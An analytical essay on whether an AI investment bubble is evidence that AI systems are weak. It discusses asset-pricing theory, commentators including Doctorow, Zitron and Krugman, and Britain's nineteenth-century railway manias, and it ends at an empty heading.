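# Does an AI bubble mean that AI does not work? Inferring capability from financial prices

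## What would it mean for AI to be a bubble, and what would it mean for AI not to work?

An AI bubble is a period in which shares in artificial intelligence (AI) companies, and other assets tied to AI, sell for far more than is justified by the profits they will bring their owners. Economists disagree about whether one is under way. Owen Lamont, a fund manager and former finance professor, answered "not yet" in January 2026, but in November, as AI shares fell, he put the probability at 70 percent (Lichtenberg, *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble*, 2026).

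A second dispute is about what AI systems can do and how quickly they are improving. Commentators who think the shares are overpriced often conclude from this that the systems can do less than their makers claim. Whether that inference is sound depends on what determines a share price.

### Price and fundamental value

A share entitles its owner to part of a company's future cash. An article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, *Bridging Between Policymakers’ and Economists’ Views on Bubbles* (2018), accordingly defines an asset's fundamental value as the present discounted value of the dividends that investors expect from it over its lifetime. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, a study of AI asset prices, give the standard calculation, which written out year by year is:

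V = FCF₁/(1 + r) + FCF₂/(1 + r)² + … + FCF_T/(1 + r)^T + TV/(1 + r)^T

FCF is free cash flow, the cash a company has left each year after paying for its running costs and investments. TV, the terminal value, is an estimate of what the company will be worth at the end of year T, when the detailed forecast stops. The discount rate r is the yearly return that investors require for waiting and for bearing risk. It matters a great deal for a company whose profits are far off. If r rises from 5 to 6 percent, the present value of $100 due in ten years falls from $61 to $56, but that of $100 due in thirty years falls from $23 to $17, a loss of a quarter. Long-term interest rates, after inflation, rose by about one percentage point in 2026. Lamont counted that as a reason to think shares were more overvalued than before, and his reasoning did not require AI systems to have become any worse.

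The cash flows in the formula are averages over possible futures. Suppose a company has a 5 percent chance of being worth $20 trillion and a 95 percent chance of being worth nothing. Its fundamental value is $1 trillion, so a buyer who pays that price has not overpaid, even though the buyer will probably lose everything. The economist Jason Furman made a similar point when he told Paul Krugman, in Krugman's *bubbel trubbel* (2026), that the AI company Anthropic does not need a very high chance of "taking over everything in the world" to justify its valuation.

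A bubble is whatever part of the price remains after fundamental value. In symbols,

P = F + B

where P is the price, F the fundamental value and B the bubble component. Why would anybody pay B? One answer is resale. A buyer may knowingly pay too much if somebody else will pay more later, and in the simplest version of this theory B has to grow at the investors' required rate of return for as long as it survives. At 8 percent, it doubles every nine years. Other theories put B down to overconfidence, to people projecting recent gains into the future, and to the difficulty pessimists have in betting against a rising share.

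"Boom and bust" is a looser term for a large rise in price followed by a large fall. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, a history of technological booms, Goldfarb and Kirsch reserve the word "bubble" for episodes in which investors behaved foolishly, and treat the rest as reasonable bets that turned out badly. They admit that the two look the same in hindsight. Radio worked throughout the period in which shares in the Radio Corporation of America rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929, then fell to $15 in 1932. We cannot tell from the price record alone whether the buyers of 1929 were foolish or had made a defensible overestimate of the company's future cash.

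### Why a bubble is hard to identify while it lasts

Only P is visible. F depends on cash that nobody has received yet, and the Chicago Fed article calls it "essentially impossible" to measure for long-lived assets. An analyst therefore works with an estimate, E, and the gap between price and estimate has two parts:

P − E = (P − F) + (F − E)

The first bracket is the bubble component, and the second is the analyst's mistake. Wang and Chen compute the gap in logarithms and call it residual exuberance. They warn that a large gap may only mean that the analyst left out something valuable, such as a company's chance to expand into new markets.

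Eugene Fama, a University of Chicago economist who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics, named this the joint-hypothesis problem. Any test of whether a market misprices assets also tests the model that supplies the "right" price, so when a test fails, either the market or the model could be at fault. Fama told Walker in the interview *Eugene Fama* that nobody can judge whether prices reflect the available information "unless you take a stance on what the price should be".

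Campbell (2014), in *Empirical Asset Pricing*, describes a 1981 study in which Robert Shiller compared American share prices with the dividends that companies later paid. If prices were good forecasts of discounted dividends, the discounted dividends should have varied more than the prices, because a forecast leaves out the surprises. They varied much less. If the discount rate is constant, as Shiller assumed, this suggests that investors got carried away. But an economist who thinks that investors reasonably demand higher returns at some times than at others can try to explain the same swings without a bubble. Eugene Fama and Shiller shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics and still disagreed on this point.

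Some financial economists deny that bubbles exist, and Fama is at least close to that view. In a 2013 interview that Guo replayed in *Are we in an AI bubble?* (2026), he said the word "drives me nuts". He complains that people are always warning that prices are too high, and that the public honors those who turn out right and forgets the others. For that reason, he said in 2010, most bubbles are "twenty-twenty hindsight" (quoted by Econlib, an economics reference site).

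Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) took up the challenge in *Bubbles for Fama* by examining 40 cases since 1928 in which the shares of an American industry had more than doubled in two years, both outright and relative to the market. In 21 of them, prices then crashed, falling by at least 40 percent within two years. Average returns across all 40 were about the same as the market's, so Fama was right about the average, but crashes were more likely after steeper rises. The probability of a crash went from 20 percent after a 50 percent gain over the market to 80 percent after a 150 percent gain. The timing was harder to predict. Even in the cases that crashed, prices peaked on average six months after the doubling that qualified them for the study, and 30 percent higher. Furman himself called Tesla shares a bubble in April 2017, and they have since risen by about 2,000 percent.

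Careful judgments about whether AI is a bubble are therefore expressed as probabilities. Lamont's 70 percent estimate rests on four signs, none of which measures an AI system: high valuations, a widespread belief that prices are in a bubble, inflows of new investors' money, and companies issuing more shares than they buy back. The last sign appeared only in 2026, and Lamont is unsure how to interpret it. Executives may be selling because they think their companies' shares are overpriced, or because they need money for data centers.

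### From capability to price

The price of a share in an AI company depends on several estimates besides what its systems can do, and investors can get any of them wrong.

| Link | What the investor has to estimate | An error that makes the share too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the systems can do, now and later | They fail at tasks that investors expected them to perform |
| Usefulness to buyers | What those tasks are worth to a business or a household | They perform the tasks, but the tasks matter less than investors thought |
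| Revenue | What buyers will pay | Buyers benefit greatly but find a cheap or free version good enough |
| Profit kept by the maker | What remains after costs and competition | Chips, electricity and price cuts absorb the revenue |
| Timing | When the profit arrives | It arrives years late |
| Discount rate | The return that investors should require | Interest rates rise, or the profits prove riskier than they seemed |

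Only the first row concerns what AI can do. An example with invented figures illustrates how much the other rows can affect prices. Suppose investors judge capability and usefulness exactly right, and AI will bring its buyers $500 billion of benefit every year forever. Investors expect the makers to collect $200 billion of that each year as revenue and keep $60 billion as profit, starting next year, and they discount at 8 percent. A constant annual profit that never ends is worth one year's profit divided by the discount rate, so they value the makers at $750 billion.

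Suppose that competition cuts the yearly profit to $20 billion. The makers are then worth $250 billion. If that profit also starts five years late, they are worth $170 billion. If the correct discount rate was also 10 percent all along, they are worth about $124 billion. In that last case, investors paid six times the fundamental value without misjudging the technology, and they might have overpaid even if they had underrated it.

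In *Pop! Goes the Bubble* (2026), Krugman argues that there is an AI bubble, but he calls AI "a remarkable technology" and grants, for the sake of argument, that it will speed up growth and shift income from workers to owners of capital. He doubts that today's leading companies will collect the profits, given the competition they face. Economists use the term "value capture" for the share of a technology's value that its makers keep.

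News about competition can raise a price just as sharply. In 1879 the National Bell Telephone Company struggled to sell its $100 shares and got only $50 each. It then agreed with Western Union, the dominant telegraph company, that each would stay out of the other's business. The agreement removed a rival but did not improve the telephone, and within months, according to Goldfarb and Kirsch, Bell was selling its shares for $600.

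Leicht points out in *Bubble Politics* that nobody can invest in "AI being a big deal" as such. Investors buy stakes in chipmakers, cloud companies, model developers and start-ups, and Wang and Chen argue that one of these layers can be in a bubble while another is worth its price.

### Three meanings of "AI does not work"

Capability needs a definition as strict as that of fundamental value. *The Conflation Problem* (Pellon, 2026) offers a usable one: a system has a capability if it performs a stated task better than a stated baseline, under stated conditions, on a stated measure. Having a capability in this sense does not imply understanding or consciousness. The capability trend is how these measurements change over time. Under these definitions, the complaint that AI does not work splits into three claims that need different evidence.

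Taken literally, "AI does not work" means that AI systems fail all such tests, as cold fusion did. Cold fusion caused great excitement in 1989, but other laboratories could not reproduce the results, and the field collapsed. One sound, repeatable success is enough to refute the claim about AI, and AI has had many. In 2020, for example, AlphaFold2 predicted the shapes of proteins with nearly the accuracy of laboratory experiments. The literal claim is therefore false, and a fall in share prices would not change that.

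A more serious claim is that companies oversell what their systems can do at present. Checking it requires comparing the advertising with independent tests on the work that buyers want done. Pellon describes a 2023 trial with 758 management consultants. On tasks within the AI's range, those who used it were 25 percent faster and their work was 40 percent higher in quality. On tasks beyond its range they did worse, and they could not easily tell which kind of task they were doing. AI models have improved so much since then that the figures are out of date, but the design is the right one for testing the claim. Evidence that a popular benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) rewards skills of little use outside the test would also be relevant.

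The third claim is a forecast that the capability trend will stall. The direct evidence on this is how measured performance changes over time. On SWE-bench, a benchmark made of real software faults, the best score rose from 1.7 percent in October 2023 to between 40 and 49 percent in December 2024. A stall would be likely if scores levelled off well below the maximum while developers kept spending more, whereas levelling off near 100 percent would only mean that the test had become too easy. Shortages of chips, data, electricity or money would also be evidence for a stall, and a crash could itself slow AI down by reducing funding. A contributor to *If an AI financial bubble popped, how much would that change*, an online discussion, distinguishes that possibility from the idea that a crash would be evidence that progress had been less likely all along.

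Each of these claims can be true without the next. Companies may oversell a system that improves enormously within a year, and a system they describe honestly may never get any better. In practice, people confuse them. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a December 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that signs of a bubble also count against the idea that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) is imminent. It gives three reasons: generative AI makes no profit, it does little of practical value for businesses, and optimism about it rests on contrived benchmarks. The first reason concerns the claim about profit, and the second mixes usefulness with capability. The third is an argument about capability, and it would be equally strong or weak if AI shares were cheap.

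### The inference as an argument

Set out in steps, the inference from price to capability runs as follows.

1. Assets tied to AI sell for well above their fundamental value.
2. *Missing premise:* when assets tied to a technology sell for well above their fundamental value, the reason is that investors have believed exaggerated claims about what the technology can do.
3. Therefore, claims about what AI systems can do are exaggerated.

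The conclusion follows from the two premises together, but people who make the argument tend to state only the first. Pellon found this gap in an essay by the writer Cory Doctorow, who concludes from the financial motives behind AI hype that the technology is weak, without showing why one implies the other.

If the second premise means "the reason is always", it is false, because any of the last five links in the chain can produce the same overpricing. If it means "the reason is usually", it is a historical claim that would have to be checked against past bubbles. Even if true, it would support only a modest conclusion. Much of what investors pay for is capability they expect AI to have years from now, so they may be exaggerating future capability even if present systems are exactly as good as advertised. An exaggerated forecast also doesn't mean that progress has stalled. Investors who paid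 for a tenfold improvement and got a fivefold one would have overpaid for a technology that was still improving fast.

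## Who argues from an AI bubble to weak AI, and who rejects the step?

The writers best known for calling AI a bubble also tend to think little of what it can do, but they mostly do not derive the second opinion from the first. Pellon accuses Cory Doctorow, a science fiction writer and digital rights activist, of making that inference, but Doctorow's own texts support only a small part of the accusation.

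### Doctorow's two arguments

In January 2026 the Guardian published Doctorow's essay *AI companies will fail. We can salvage something from the wreckage*. Its financial half is about how investors value growth. They pay a high multiple of earnings for a company they expect to grow, but Google already has about 90 percent of the search market and cannot grow much there. When investors notice that growth is slowing, the multiple drops, as it did when Facebook lost $240 billion in market value in early 2022. Doctorow thinks technology executives therefore keep promoting new markets to investors: first cryptocurrency, then the metaverse, now AI.

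Doctorow makes a second set of claims about what AI can do, which none of the points above show. He describes "reverse centaurs", workers who serve a machine instead of being helped by it. One example is a hospital that buys software to read scans, fires nine of its ten radiologists, and leaves the tenth to check the software's output and take the blame for its mistakes. He also notes that AI systems sometimes write code that calls software libraries that do not exist, which creates a security risk. A reader can check how often this happens without looking at share prices.

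Pellon reduces Doctorow's essay to five premises and the conclusion that AI's capabilities are "largely illusory", then objects that nothing connects the premises about markets to that conclusion. But two of the five premises are about what AI does at work, and Pellon also disputes Doctorow's examples one by one, which would be unnecessary if the bubble were Doctorow's only evidence. Some of these replies also miss Doctorow's point. Against the radiology example, Pellon cites a 2020 study in which an AI system reading American mammograms cut false positives by 5.7 percentage points and false negatives by 9.4. That is a good result, but Doctorow objects to how the hospital uses the software, and a hospital could overload its last radiologist even if the software were excellent.

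Pellon also argues that the evidence for what AI can and cannot do is independent of how investors feel about it. Doctorow himself makes nearly the same point. In *AI solipsists and AI cynics* (2026), he writes that without the "stock-swindle", people would call AI's applications plug-ins and treat them like any other technology. He had already explicitly rejected the inference from price to capability in March, in *Three more AI psychoses* (2026), on his blog Pluralistic. He writes that the utility of AI products depends on whether people find good uses for them, not on "whether the funding for the technology was fraudulent", and he calls it "nuts" to deny the experience of skilled programmers who find AI useful.

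Pellon is right on a narrower point. AI companies also make very large claims, such as the prediction that their systems will do most of the jobs in the economy, and Doctorow relies heavily on the companies' motives when responding to them. In the July post, Doctorow lists several of these predictions, declares that none is plausible, and moves straight on to why billionaires believe them. A motive to exaggerate is a good reason not to take a company's word, but it does not make the claim false, and somebody still has to test the system.

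Doctorow does offer a technical argument in *Is There Life After AI?* (2026), an interview Jacobin published on October 29. He explains that programmers of older chess software first built a model of the board, the pieces and the rules. A large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) has no such model built in. It learns statistical relationships from enormous amounts of data, so he calls it "theory-free", and it sometimes puts a piece on a square that another piece already occupies. He takes this to show that it does not know it is playing chess.

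An illegal chess move is at least the right kind of evidence, because it is a failure at a defined task. But researchers can count illegal moves, and later models may make fewer of them. The way a system was built also doesn't settle what it can do. The language models that improved so quickly on SWE-bench were just as "theory-free" as the ones Doctorow describes.

His argument that AI companies will fail does not depend on any claim about what AI can do, in chess or elsewhere. In the March Pluralistic post, he puts the industry's losses at $600 to $700 billion and its revenue at no more than $60 billion a year. He says the chips and data centers last two or three years, though the companies spread the cost over five. Even five years of that revenue would total only $300 billion. He adds that every new user increases the AI companies' losses, whereas every new user of the early web reduced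 its losses.

If he is right about all of this, the companies are selling their product for less than it costs to supply, which is terrible for shareholders. But a company can only lose money on heavy use if people are using the product heavily. Heavy use doesn't prove the product is good, since people use plenty of bad free software, but it is hardly a sign that the product does nothing.

Doctorow's theory of who buys AI shares makes it even harder to infer capability from price. John Maynard Keynes compared investing to a contest won by whoever guesses which face the other entrants will find prettiest. Doctorow thinks that many AI investors are playing this game. They don't believe in AI, but they expect others to, and they hope to sell before the crash. If so, the price of an AI share is poor evidence of what its owners believe about the technology. The missing premise in the inference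 was that overpricing comes from investors who believed exaggerated claims about capability, and the investors Doctorow describes didn't believe them. His account still requires someone to be fooled, namely the bosses who replace workers with chatbots, but he assumes from the start that the chatbots can't do the work rather than deducing it from the price.

Doctorow also considers the question of capability secondary. In Jacobin's *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI* (2026), he says what a machine does matters much less than who it does it for and who it does it to.

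### Zitron and Merchant

Ed Zitron runs a public relations firm and writes *Where's Your Ed At*, a newsletter about the technology industry that had more than 80,000 subscribers by 2026. The blogger Nick Heer, quoted in *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026), says the newsletter has two main themes, AI's economic case and its usefulness, and that Zitron is "zealously opposed" to the possibility of either. Zitron gives separate evidence against each.

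The financial evidence is largely accounting. OpenAI reported revenue of $13.1 billion and a loss of $8 billion for 2025. In *Why Are We Still Doing This?*, a 2026 issue of Where's Your Ed At, Zitron calls these numbers unlikely. He had earlier reported revenue of only $4.3 billion for the first nine months of 2025, with $8.67 billion spent on inference, or running the models for users. For both sets of figures to be right, OpenAI would have needed $8.8 billion in revenue in the last three months, twice as much as in the previous nine. If Zitron's figures are correct, OpenAI was spending about two dollars on running its models for every dollar it earned, but that doesn't measure how good the models' answers were.

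In *This Is Worse Than The Dot Com Bubble*, Zitron (2026) draws his evidence about products from watching them during a week at the Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas. LG showed a household robot that folded laundry very slowly, in limited circumstances, and sometimes failed even then. Lenovo hired the Sphere, a giant arena, to introduce an assistant that summarized notifications and found a children's present by searching the web. Zitron points out that other products had been able to do these things for years.

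This is a fair check on advertising, and it supports the claim that companies oversell what they have, but it is much weaker evidence about what AI can do. Lenovo's assistant ran on OpenAI's models, so a dull demonstration may reflect what Lenovo chose to do with them. A gadget trade show is also an odd place to look for the best AI systems, and a single visit cannot establish a trend.

Zitron accepts that language models have uses, although he sometimes sounds as if he doesn't. In *The Generative AI Con*, from early 2025, he says so and complains that he is tired of having to write it. He calls the industry built on top of the models a con. He gives little weight to anecdotes from people who like the software.

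Brian Merchant, a technology journalist, says less about capability than either. His October 2025 article for WIRED, *AI Is the Bubble to Burst Them All*, applies Goldfarb and Kirsch's study of past bubbles to AI and concludes that AI fits the pattern. Their criteria are things like uncertainty about how a technology will make money and the presence of inexperienced investors, so AI could meet all of them and still work very well.

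The nearest example of an argument from an AI bubble to weak AI is the December 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which treats signs of a bubble as evidence that artificial general intelligence is not imminent, but also gives a separate argument about misleading benchmarks. Pellon's summary of Doctorow comes closer to inferring weak AI from a bubble alone than anything Doctorow wrote.

### Arguing from capability to price

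Several critics argue in the opposite direction, from evidence that AI systems are unreliable to the conclusion that buyers will be disappointed and the shares are therefore overpriced. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, has argued this way since at least 2024. He holds that the models produce made-up information because of how they work, and that making them larger will not fix this. He expects that businesses that try them will therefore not trust them with much, and that revenue will fall short of what investors expect. He also argues that the leading companies will have to cut prices because they build similar models by similar methods. Price cuts would hurt the companies even if the models were reliable.

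Doctorow (2023) made a version of the argument in *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*, a column for the magazine Locus, and here he did connect capability to money. He had no doubt that there was a bubble. In a passage that the news site Slashdot excerpted, he divided the uses of AI by how much is at stake and how much customers will pay. Some low-stakes uses, such as drawing pictures of children's role-playing characters, bring in little money. In high-stakes uses, AI may make the work better but also more expensive, and few customers want that. He could think of no use that was both low-stakes and lucrative.

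An example with invented figures shows why high stakes could have this effect. Suppose a firm pays an employee $100 to write a report, and AI can draft it for $5. If mistakes would do little harm, someone can skim the draft for $10, and the firm saves $85. If a mistake could ruin the firm and mistakes are hard to spot, someone may have to redo all of the reasoning for $100, which brings the total to $105. The report may be better, because it has in effect been done twice, but the firm has saved nothing that it could use to pay the AI company more.

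This argument is reasonable, but it depends entirely on the cost of checking. If the system makes fewer mistakes, or makes them where software can catch them, the firm can check less and recover the saving. Doctorow was writing in December 2023, about systems far weaker than today's, so anyone who uses his argument now needs current error rates and checking costs. Even those are not quite enough, because investors are paying for future systems. Marcus tries to fill that gap by claiming that the errors are built in, and his argument is much weaker if he is wrong about that.

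Still, the argument from capability to price has a better structure than the argument from price to capability. Getting from what AI can do to what a share is worth takes six estimates. If investors have overestimated one of them, the shares are too expensive, unless they have underestimated another by enough to make up for it. But showing that the shares are too expensive does not show which estimate was wrong.

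The argument from weak AI to a bubble is easily confused with the argument from a bubble to weak AI because both can use the same causal story. For example, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) argues that marketing has vastly overrated what current AI can achieve, and that this has created a bubble. If independent tests show that marketing has overrated AI, that is a good reason to expect shares to be overpriced. But a reader who starts with the high prices and concludes that marketing must have overrated AI is reasoning from an effect to one of its possible causes, like a doctor who diagnoses malaria from a fever alone. Many other things cause fevers, so the doctor needs a blood test.

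### Those who accept both the bubble and the technology

OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told reporters in August 2025 that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, but that AI was the most important thing to happen in a very long time. He expected some people to lose enormous sums. In October, at a conference in Turin, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos argued that the bubble might do some good. He called it an "industrial" bubble rather than a financial one like the banking crisis of 2008. In an industrial bubble, he said, investors fund both good and bad ideas because they can't tell them apart, and society keeps the inventions that work. He cited biotechnology in the 1990s, when many investors lost their money but some companies developed life-saving drugs.

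Both men have a lot at stake in this view. Altman's company needs investors to keep paying for data centers, and he told the same reporters that he expected the company to spend trillions of dollars on them. His example of overexcitement was the high valuation of start-ups with "three people and an idea", which compete with OpenAI for money and staff. Bezos is a major shareholder in Amazon, which builds data centers on a vast scale and has invested in Anthropic. The word "industrial" is comforting to people in that position because it suggests that the money will have been well spent even if investors never get it back.

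Ray Dalio, who founded the hedge fund Bridgewater, has less obvious self-interest. In January 2025 he told the Financial Times that AI would certainly change the world, but that some people were confusing the success of the technology with the success of investments in it. In November 2025 he said on CNBC that the market was in bubble territory, though he did not think this alone was a reason to sell. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who invests in AI companies, also accepts the technology, but unlike the others he doubts that there is a bubble. In 2025 he said a bubble was unlikely because he had never seen computing capacity that software did not eventually use up.

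Krugman has no AI company to promote, and he gives the fullest reasoning of the group. In *Technology Bubbles*, Krugman (2025) describes Britain in the 1840s, a time of enormous optimism about railways, huge spending on construction and soaring share prices. He writes that the enthusiasts were right about railways, but that a technology can transform an economy without enriching the businesses "at the cutting edge". He is not an AI booster, and in the same article he compares the phrase "generative AI" to "cheese food", a label for something that is not quite what it looks like.

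Altman's and Bezos's interests are a good reason not to treat their praise of AI as evidence that it works. But the claim that a bubble and a working technology can coexist does not rest on anyone's word, since Krugman supports it with a historical case that anybody can look up. The critics also have something to sell. Zitron charges $70 a year for a newsletter about the finances of the AI bubble, and Doctorow published a book on AI in June 2026. That is not a reason to dismiss their accounting either.

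The real disagreement between the two camps is over what a bubble leaves behind. Zitron (2026) writes of bubbles in *Bursting Bubbles*, "They're always, without fail, destructive." Doctorow is closer to Bezos here, since in 2023 he had already distinguished technology bubbles that leave something useful behind from those that do not. In his Guardian essay, his example of something useful is the fiber-optic cable laid by WorldCom, a telecommunications company whose chief executive went to prison for fraud. He expects some AI tools to survive as well, but he has been gloomier about the largest models. In *The real (economic) AI apocalypse is nigh* (2025), he predicted that their owners would switch them off once the money stopped, by which time the workers the models had replaced would be gone.

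### After the fall in AI shares

AI shares fell sharply in November 2026, but this does not seem to have changed many minds about AI itself. Zitron's *Bursting Bubbles*, published on November 20, two weeks after the worst day, repeats his view that bubbles are irrational and that cynical people keep them going. On December 1, he was still advertising his coverage of the AI bubble at the top of another piece, *The Rot-Bomb Bubble*. Lamont changed position most clearly, going from "not yet" to thinking a bubble likely, but for reasons unrelated to what AI can do.

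Krugman also became more certain that there was a bubble. In October 2025 he warned that there might be a huge one, and in 2026 he argued that there is one. His view of the technology, if it changed at all, became more favorable. He had earlier compared generative AI to cheese food, but by then he was calling AI "a remarkable technology".

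## What did Britain's railway manias show about railways?

Krugman used the British railway boom of the 1840s, often called the Railway Mania, as his example of a technology that succeeded while its investors did badly. Britain also had railway booms in the 1830s and the 1860s. Investors were betting on steam railways in all three, but those who held their shares through the crash did well out of the 1830s boom and badly out of the other two.

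### The mania of the 1840s

By 1843 British companies ran about 2,000 miles of railway, which connected most of the big English cities, and The Economist thought most of the great lines were finished. Then good harvests, low interest rates and rising railway dividends brought investors back. A company needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell, so the mileage Parliament authorized each year is a fair measure of the excitement. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko 2010) gives the totals as 91 miles in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. By 1850 the figure was 8. Companies abandoned or postponed many of the authorized lines. Parliament authorized about 9,800 miles from 1844 to 1848, but the network grew by only about 5,300 miles between 1843 and 1852.

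That was still an enormous amount of building. Investors typically put down a tenth of a share's price and owed the rest in instalments as construction went on, so spending peaked in 1847, two years after share prices did. It reached £43.9 million that year, or 7.3 percent of national income, when the government's whole budget was about £50 million. Private individuals supplied nearly all the money for the railways. Odlyzko estimates that there were about twice as many railway construction laborers as soldiers in the British Army.

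Accounts differ on how far share prices rose and fell, partly because historians have built indexes from different sets of companies. In *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, Gareth Campbell (2012) tracked the railways that were already running when the boom began. Their shares rose 72 percent between January 1843 and August 8, 1845, and by the end of 1850 they were 27 percent below their January 1843 level. Campbell and Turner (2012) used a wider index in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*. It peaked on the same day and had fallen 66 percent by April 1850. Quinn and Turner (2020) report in *Democratising Speculation* that prices more than doubled during the boom.

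Share prices began to fall in the autumn of 1845, when potato blight damaged the harvest, the Bank of England raised interest rates, and investors saw how many new lines the promoters were planning. Dividends held up for longer. On the established railways that Campbell studied, they averaged 4.4 percent of the shares' face value at the start of 1843, 7.3 percent in July 1847, and 2.9 percent by the end of 1850. Someone who bought shares in these railways when share prices peaked had lost 44 percent by then, even counting dividends. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares that had originally cost £50 each, rose to £120, and were worth £20 by the end of 1849.

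Odlyzko traces the losses to three forecasting errors. The new lines cost about 50 percent more to build than promoters had projected, running costs took about half of revenue instead of 40 percent, and revenue was 30 to 40 percent below forecast. To see how these errors multiply, suppose the promoters of a hypothetical line expected to spend £1 million on construction and make £70,000 a year, a return of 7 percent, which was typical of the official projections. With running costs at 40 percent of revenue, that requires revenue of about £117,000. If revenue is 35 percent lower, half of it goes on running costs, and construction costs £1.5 million, the line makes about £38,000, a return of 2.5 percent, even if the trains run exactly as promised.

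### The booms of the 1830s and 1860s

The boom of the 1830s followed the success of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, Britain's first modern passenger line, which opened in 1830. Parliament authorized about 1,700 miles of railway between 1835 and 1837. A financial panic then set off a depression that lasted until 1843, and in Odlyzko's composite example of a typical company, shares on which investors had paid £18 traded for £9.

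Construction costs had roughly doubled as well. For six prominent lines, 1843 revenue was 80 percent of the promoters' 1836 forecast and profit was 89 percent, but the lines had cost 204 percent of the estimate, so they returned 4.5 percent instead of the promised 10.3 percent. That was disappointing, but government bonds paid only about 3 percent, and railway dividends kept rising. By the mid-1840s, investors looked back on the episode as a triumph. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) calls it a wildly speculative mania that was nevertheless profitable.

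The boom of the 1860s is much less well known than that of the 1840s, although it added about as much track. *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) describes how companies with opaque accounts used new financial devices to raise immense sums. The boom ended in financial crashes in 1866 and 1867. Odlyzko told the economist Tim Harford, for *Are bubbles good, actually?* (2025), that it was "a disaster for investors", and he thinks it is debatable whether the public gained more than the investors lost.

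### The railways after the crash

Share prices fell by about two-thirds between 1845 and 1850, but over the same years railway revenue more than doubled.

| Year | Miles open | Passenger revenue (£ million) | Freight revenue (£ million) | Revenue per mile (£) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 2,044 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 2,202 |
| 1845 | 2,441 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 2,499 |
| 1850 | 6,621 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 1,918 |
| 1855 | 8,280 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 2,476 |
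| 1860 | 10,433 | 12.2 | 14.2 | 2,530 |

These figures, from Odlyzko, understate the growth in travel, because fares fell and many of the new passengers went third class. On the ten largest railways, third-class traffic nearly tripled between 1843 and 1846. Trains attracted passengers because even the early ones were cheaper than horse-drawn coaches and two or three times as fast.

Shareholders suffered anyway, partly because companies were adding track faster than they were adding customers. Revenue per mile (last column) fell by more than a quarter between 1845 and 1848 and did not regain its 1845 level until 1856. The railways kept growing. By 1905 railways in Britain and Ireland took in £109.4 million a year, or 6 percent of national income, and in the early 1920s the network reached about 24,000 miles.

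Economic historians often measure what a technology like the railways is worth to its users as a "social saving". They estimate what it would have cost to move the same people and goods without railways, then subtract what customers paid. They may also add a value for the time saved. A crude version assumes that coaches, carts and canals would have cost twice as much as trains. The saving then equals the railways' revenue, which was £12.7 million in 1850 (2.4 percent of national income) and £26.4 million in 1860 (3.5 percent).

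The doubling is an assumption. If the alternatives had cost only 50% more than rail, the saving would be half as large. The method also exaggerates the benefit, because many people would have stayed at home at double the price. But this version leaves out the value of faster journeys, which Campbell singles out as a benefit to the economy, and of businesses that could not have existed without cheap transport. According to Odlyzko, before railways the price of coal could double within a dozen miles of the mine, even on good roads.

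### Could the investors have known?

Odlyzko argues that investors had enough information to see that they would lose money. In late 1845, optimists talked about a network of at least 20,000 miles, which would cost £400 million at the promoters' own estimate of £20,000 a mile. Investors hoped for dividends of 10 percent, which meant £40 million of profit a year, and running costs would take at least a third of revenue. Revenue therefore had to rise from £6.1 million in 1845 to £60 million, as much as the national government collected in taxes, by about 1850.

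Odlyzko thinks the industry's own forecasting method was enough to show that so much traffic would not appear. Forecasters known as traffic takers estimated a new line's revenue from existing road traffic, assuming that the line would carry twice as many passengers as the coaches had. This worked remarkably well in the 1830s. The tax on coaches depended on their capacity, and a widely read book had used the tax records to estimate that passengers traveled 358 million miles by coach in 1834. Twice that distance, at the usual twopence a mile, comes to about £6 million. Freight brought in a little over half as much as passengers, so railways across the whole country could be expected to earn about £9 million.

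Yet the traffic takers' forecasts for individual lines added up to at least £24 million, probably because the takers had counted some traffic more than once. Few people added the forecasts together. Most critics of the boom, including The Times and The Economist, worried about where the money for construction would come from, and many of them assumed that the lines would be profitable once finished.

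Actual revenue in 1851 was £14.4 million. Odlyzko's check would therefore have been too low by more than a third, mainly because it ignored economic growth, but it would have been much closer than £24 million or £60 million. The timing is a more serious problem for his argument, which he considers conclusive only from mid-1846, when Parliament had authorized most of the lines. By then, share prices had been falling for most of a year. His argument is therefore stronger against the people who kept paying for construction than against those who bought shares when prices peaked.

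Campbell thinks that investors were shortsighted but rational. He compared railway shares with those of 22 other large companies, such as banks, insurers and canals, in each of 417 weeks. After adjusting for risk and size, he found that the railways look overpriced relative to their current dividends in 80 of those weeks. But railway dividends were about to rise. Once Campbell allows for how dividends actually changed over the following two years, the railways don't look overpriced in any week. When he allows for six years of changes, they look overpriced in 41 weeks. So investors predicted dividends well a year or two ahead, but not beyond that. He considers this understandable because most of the railways had only begun paying dividends around 1840, and few people could have foreseen both the blight of 1845 and the commercial crisis of 1847.

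Most of the investors were not naive either. Campbell and Turner examined the lists of people who had signed up to finance new lines. Women and clergymen, the stereotypical dupes, had pledged 1.2 percent of the capital, and merchants 30.7 percent. *'The Greatest Bubble in History'* (Campbell and Turner, 2010) tested another explanation, that prices fall because the spread of a new technology makes its risks harder for investors to avoid. Economists have also applied this theory to American railroad shares before 1861. The paper found little evidence for it in Britain.

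Odlyzko and Campbell disagree less than their language suggests. Campbell mainly tests whether established railways were priced consistently with other companies, while Odlyzko asks whether the whole industry could ever earn what investors hoped for. Investors who were right about the next two years of dividends could still have paid far too much. Whether to call that irrational depends partly on the definition, and Quinn and Turner (2020), in *Bubbles in history*, complain that historians have spent too much effort on the question. Investors were wrong about how much traffic there would be, what the lines would cost, and how long high dividends would last, but neither side blames the losses on exaggerated beliefs about what a train could do.

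### Waste and fraud

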